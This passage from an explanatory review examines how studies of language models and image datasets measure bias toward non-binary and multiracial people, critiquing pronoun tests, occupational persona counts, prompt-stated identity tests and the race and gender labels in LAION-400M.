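A second test by Tang and colleagues infers gender from pronouns alone. They gave models sentences such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and asked whether the person was male, female or non-binary. The only answer scored as correct was "male" for "he", "female" for "she" and "non-binary" for neopronouns. When a sentence combined "he" with a typically female name, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" only 41.7% of the time. But someone called Abigail who uses "he" could be a man or a non-binary person, so "non-binary" would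 not be an unreasonable guess.

A model can get every pronoun right for a non-binary person who uses "she" and still call that person a woman, use the title "Ms." or give advice meant for women. To test this, a researcher could state in a prompt that Aamari is non-binary and uses "she", then check the nouns, titles and advice in the response as well as the pronouns. Kotek and colleagues accept gender-neutral pronouns such as "they" as correct in their test, but note that using one for a person who has asked for "he" or "she" can also be misgendering.

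Pronouns are also a weak signal in hiring tests. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models CVs that were identical except for gender, using "they/them" to mark the non-binary candidates. Averaged over all models, women were 14% more likely than men to get the job. Results for non-binary candidates followed no consistent pattern, although the models generally rated them as the best qualified. The paper suggests that the models may not have interpreted "they/them" on a CV correctly. If so, the result is weak evidence of how they would treat candidates they recognised as non-binary.

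Most of the pronoun scores above come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Accuracy improved so much between 2023 and 2025 that these scores are a poor guide to the models people use in late 2026. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Neither was significantly more likely to attribute a stereotypically masculine phrase to a girl than a stereotypically feminine phrase to a boy. The test compares only these two kinds of attribution, so it doesn't measure how the models portray non-binary children.

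### Personas for 41 occupations

Researchers who study race often count the people a model generates. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, such as cook, engineer and nurse. They compared more than 1.5 million of these profiles with official labour statistics. On average, the models produced too few White and Black workers and too many Hispanic and Asian ones.

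A model could give a persona several races, but fewer than 1% of personas had more than one. The researchers call this a "near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity" and put the shortfall at 10 to 40 percentage points, depending on the occupation. The official figures imply that about 33% of cooks have more than one label, but practically none of the cook personas did.

Those official figures do not measure what most readers would understand by "mixed-race". The labour statistics treat Hispanic origin as separate from race, so a Hispanic worker usually appears in a racial category too. The researchers estimated the overlap from the published percentages:

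multi-race share = White % + Black % + Asian % + Hispanic % − 100, or 0 if the result is negative

Suppose that of 100 cooks, 35 are Hispanic and White, 40 only White, 15 only Black, 5 only Asian, 2 Black and White, and 3 American Indian. If the statistics cover four groups and count each cook in every one that applies, they show 77% White, 17% Black, 5% Asian and 35% Hispanic. These add up to 134%, so the formula gives a multi-race share of 34%. Nearly all of that comes from the 35 Hispanic and White cooks. If the two Black and White cooks had reported only Black, the result would still be 32%.

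Van der Linden and colleagues explain in an appendix that the gap mostly reflects missing combinations of Hispanic and a race, and that the official tables do not separately report combinations such as Black and White. A persona labelled only "Hispanic" may also be correct, since most Hispanic people tick only that box when a single question covers race and ethnicity.

A better comparison is the Census Bureau's estimate that 4.9% of the population is of two or more races. The figure for workers is probably somewhat lower, because multiracial Americans are younger than average. The models' share of less than 1% still looks too low, but the shortfall is a few percentage points instead of 10 to 40.

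The models' general tendency to repeat the most likely profile may explain much of that remaining shortfall. In half of the occupations, DeepSeek gave at least 97% of its personas the same race. A model that does this will leave out almost any small group, even if it has learned nothing negative about multiracial people. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest testing whether asking for "a random" engineer instead of "a typical" one produces more variety.

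The tests compared only men and women because the labour statistics have no non-binary category. Without statistics on non-binary workers, an auditor can't judge whether too few of the workers a model generates are non-binary, but could still count them.

### Stating a multiracial identity in the prompt

Many tests signal race through names. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models to rate texts that differed in the names they contained. Eighteen of the models rated texts with names associated with Black people as more aggressive. Seventeen rated people with Asian names as more intelligent, and 18 rated them as less confident. This method is hard to extend to multiracial people, for the same reason that surname-based software fails to find them.

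A tester can avoid the problem by stating the identity outright. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did this in *Framing the Narrative*, a study of whether models adjust their political answers to the user. They wrote 2,700 short biographies that gave a user's political ideology, race, gender, age and education, with "Mixed Race" as one of the races. They then added questions from national election surveys and scored the answers on a five-point scale.

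The user's stated ideology explained 10% of the variation in answers from GPT-6 Luna and 18% from Claude Haiku 5.5, both released in 2026, after adjusting for the other attributes. Race explained less than 1%. This is evidence that these models' political answers change little when users state their race.

The test does not show whether the models treat multiracial users fairly in other ways, such as when they give medical advice or assess a job application. "Mixed Race" also covers people of very different backgrounds. A researcher could easily add specific combinations, such as Black and White or Asian and White, to the biographies and compare each with the corresponding single-race biographies.

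### Labels for faces in LAION-400M

To find out who appears in the pictures used to train image models, researchers have to label the people in them. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, software labelled the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people in pictures from the web. Each person received one of seven racial or ethnic labels (Black, East Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian or White) or "unclear". The scheme had no multiracial label and did not allow more than one label per person.

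The way the researchers trained the software made ambiguous faces even harder to represent:

1. They searched picture captions for words linked to each of the seven groups.
2. Three AI models labelled the race of the people in 7 million of these pictures.
3. The researchers kept only people to whom all three models had given the same label.
4. They trained the final classifier on 25,000 pictures for each group, plus 25,000 that all three models had labelled "unclear".

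If two models labelled a woman as Black and the third labelled her as Hispanic, her picture was left out. The classifier was therefore trained on faces that were easy to categorise, but was then used to label everyone in the collection. Its accuracy of 87.4% was measured on pictures selected in the same way, so it is probably lower for ambiguous-looking faces.

People also disagree about such faces. Two human annotators labelled 648 pictures, and their agreement on race was 0.654 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier's agreement with them was almost as high, at 0.638. The annotators disagreed particularly often about whether someone was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about whether someone was Black or Latino. Some faces may therefore have no single right label, even if the aim is only to record how a person looks to others.

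The classifier uses the "unclear" label more often than people do, and the researchers prefer this caution to overgeneralising. But "unclear" may not be a good label for multiracial people, because it also covers people who are hidden or blurred. The classifier's training examples also left out sharp pictures that the three models had labelled differently, so it may still give many ambiguous faces one of the seven labels. When the researchers accepted only labels above a certain level of confidence, the share of people labelled White increased, which suggests that the stricter rule would have removed people from other groups more often.

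The gender labels are "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". "Mixed" means that the software has outlined several people of different genders as if they were one, so it is not a label for non-binary people. A person whose appearance gives no clear sign of gender may be labelled "unclear", as may someone who is partly hidden, for example behind a car. When the researchers summarised whole pictures, they labelled a picture "male" if it contained only men and people marked "unclear". A picture of a man and a non-binary person marked "unclear" is therefore labelled "male", which leaves the non-binary person out of the summary.

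Publishing the three models' separate labels would let other researchers find the faces on which the models disagreed. Some of those people would be multiracial, but others would not, and the models would agree on many multiracial people's faces. To study how the collection portrays people described as multiracial, a researcher could instead find pictures whose captions use words such as "biracial" and compare them with pictures whose captions describe people as Black or White.
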